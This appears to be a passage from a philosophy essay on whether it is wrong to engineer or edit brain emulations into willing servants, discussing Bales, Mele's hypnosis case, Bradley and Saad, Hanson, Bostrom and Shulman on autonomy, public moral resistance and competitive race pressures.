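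Bales's argument assumes that a person's autonomy depends partly on her history and her relations with others. He supports the claim about history with a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hypnotizes Beth, an easy-going student, until her psychology matches that of Ann, a hard-working one. Most people would probably say that Ann governs herself and Beth no longer does, although the two now have much the same mind. Someone who thinks that only a person's present desires matter could reject this and say that a happy servant has nothing to complain about. Bales claims only that there is a moral reason against making willing servants, and a weightier reason could override it.

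The dispute over servants made from nothing hardly matters for ems, because engineers would have to alter an em by overwriting desires it already had, and Bales explicitly sets such cases aside. A scanned accountant already has plans, opinions and people she loves before anyone edits the file. Her position is like Beth's, except that the engineers may have changed far more. One could therefore accept everything Petersen says about the Person-o-matic and still object to editing her. Bradley and Saad similarly reply that nobody could make Emma a willing servant from the start, because OpenMind has to shape her values through long training.

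An unaltered em of a docile person would avoid this objection, since her wish to serve would come from her own life. Bales might still object that the em's owner had copied her because of that wish. Resetting her every hour would also be hard to justify unless she truly did not mind deletion.

### Whether moral refusal would stop it

If enough people found these restrictions intolerable, companies could not openly sell restricted ems, even if engineers knew how to make them. The treatment of farm animals gives little reason to expect such opposition. Bradley and Saad point out that many people prefer cheap meat to more expensive meat from animals that lived well. *Superintelligence 22* reproduces Hanson's account of asking his law and economics students what kind of future robots they would want. Most seemed to want weak, stupid, short-lived ones with no independent values. When he asked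 what should happen if he became a robot himself, they said he should lose all his human privileges. But this was only one class, and the students might have answered differently if they had been speaking to an em that talked like their teacher.

Bostrom thinks people would recognize the moral status of an em more readily than that of an entirely alien mind. He worries that if the resulting ethical rules held back experiments on motives in particular, engineers might make an em dangerously intelligent before anyone had adequately tested its goals. Less scrupulous teams and countries might also take the lead. Shulman thinks an em economy would grow so fast that a country that allowed self-sacrificing ems might quickly become rich and powerful enough to dominate those that banned them. If only some countries refused to allow restricted ems, the least careful owners could therefore end up controlling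 them.

A company could use the same reasoning to excuse its treatment of Emma, saying that a worse company would otherwise develop ems first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, together they create the race they say they fear. They leave open the possibility of ems that are both safe and well treated, but want developers to wait until someone has worked out how to make them. Governments could enforce such a delay much more easily while a single em needs thousands of processors than after one can run on an office server.
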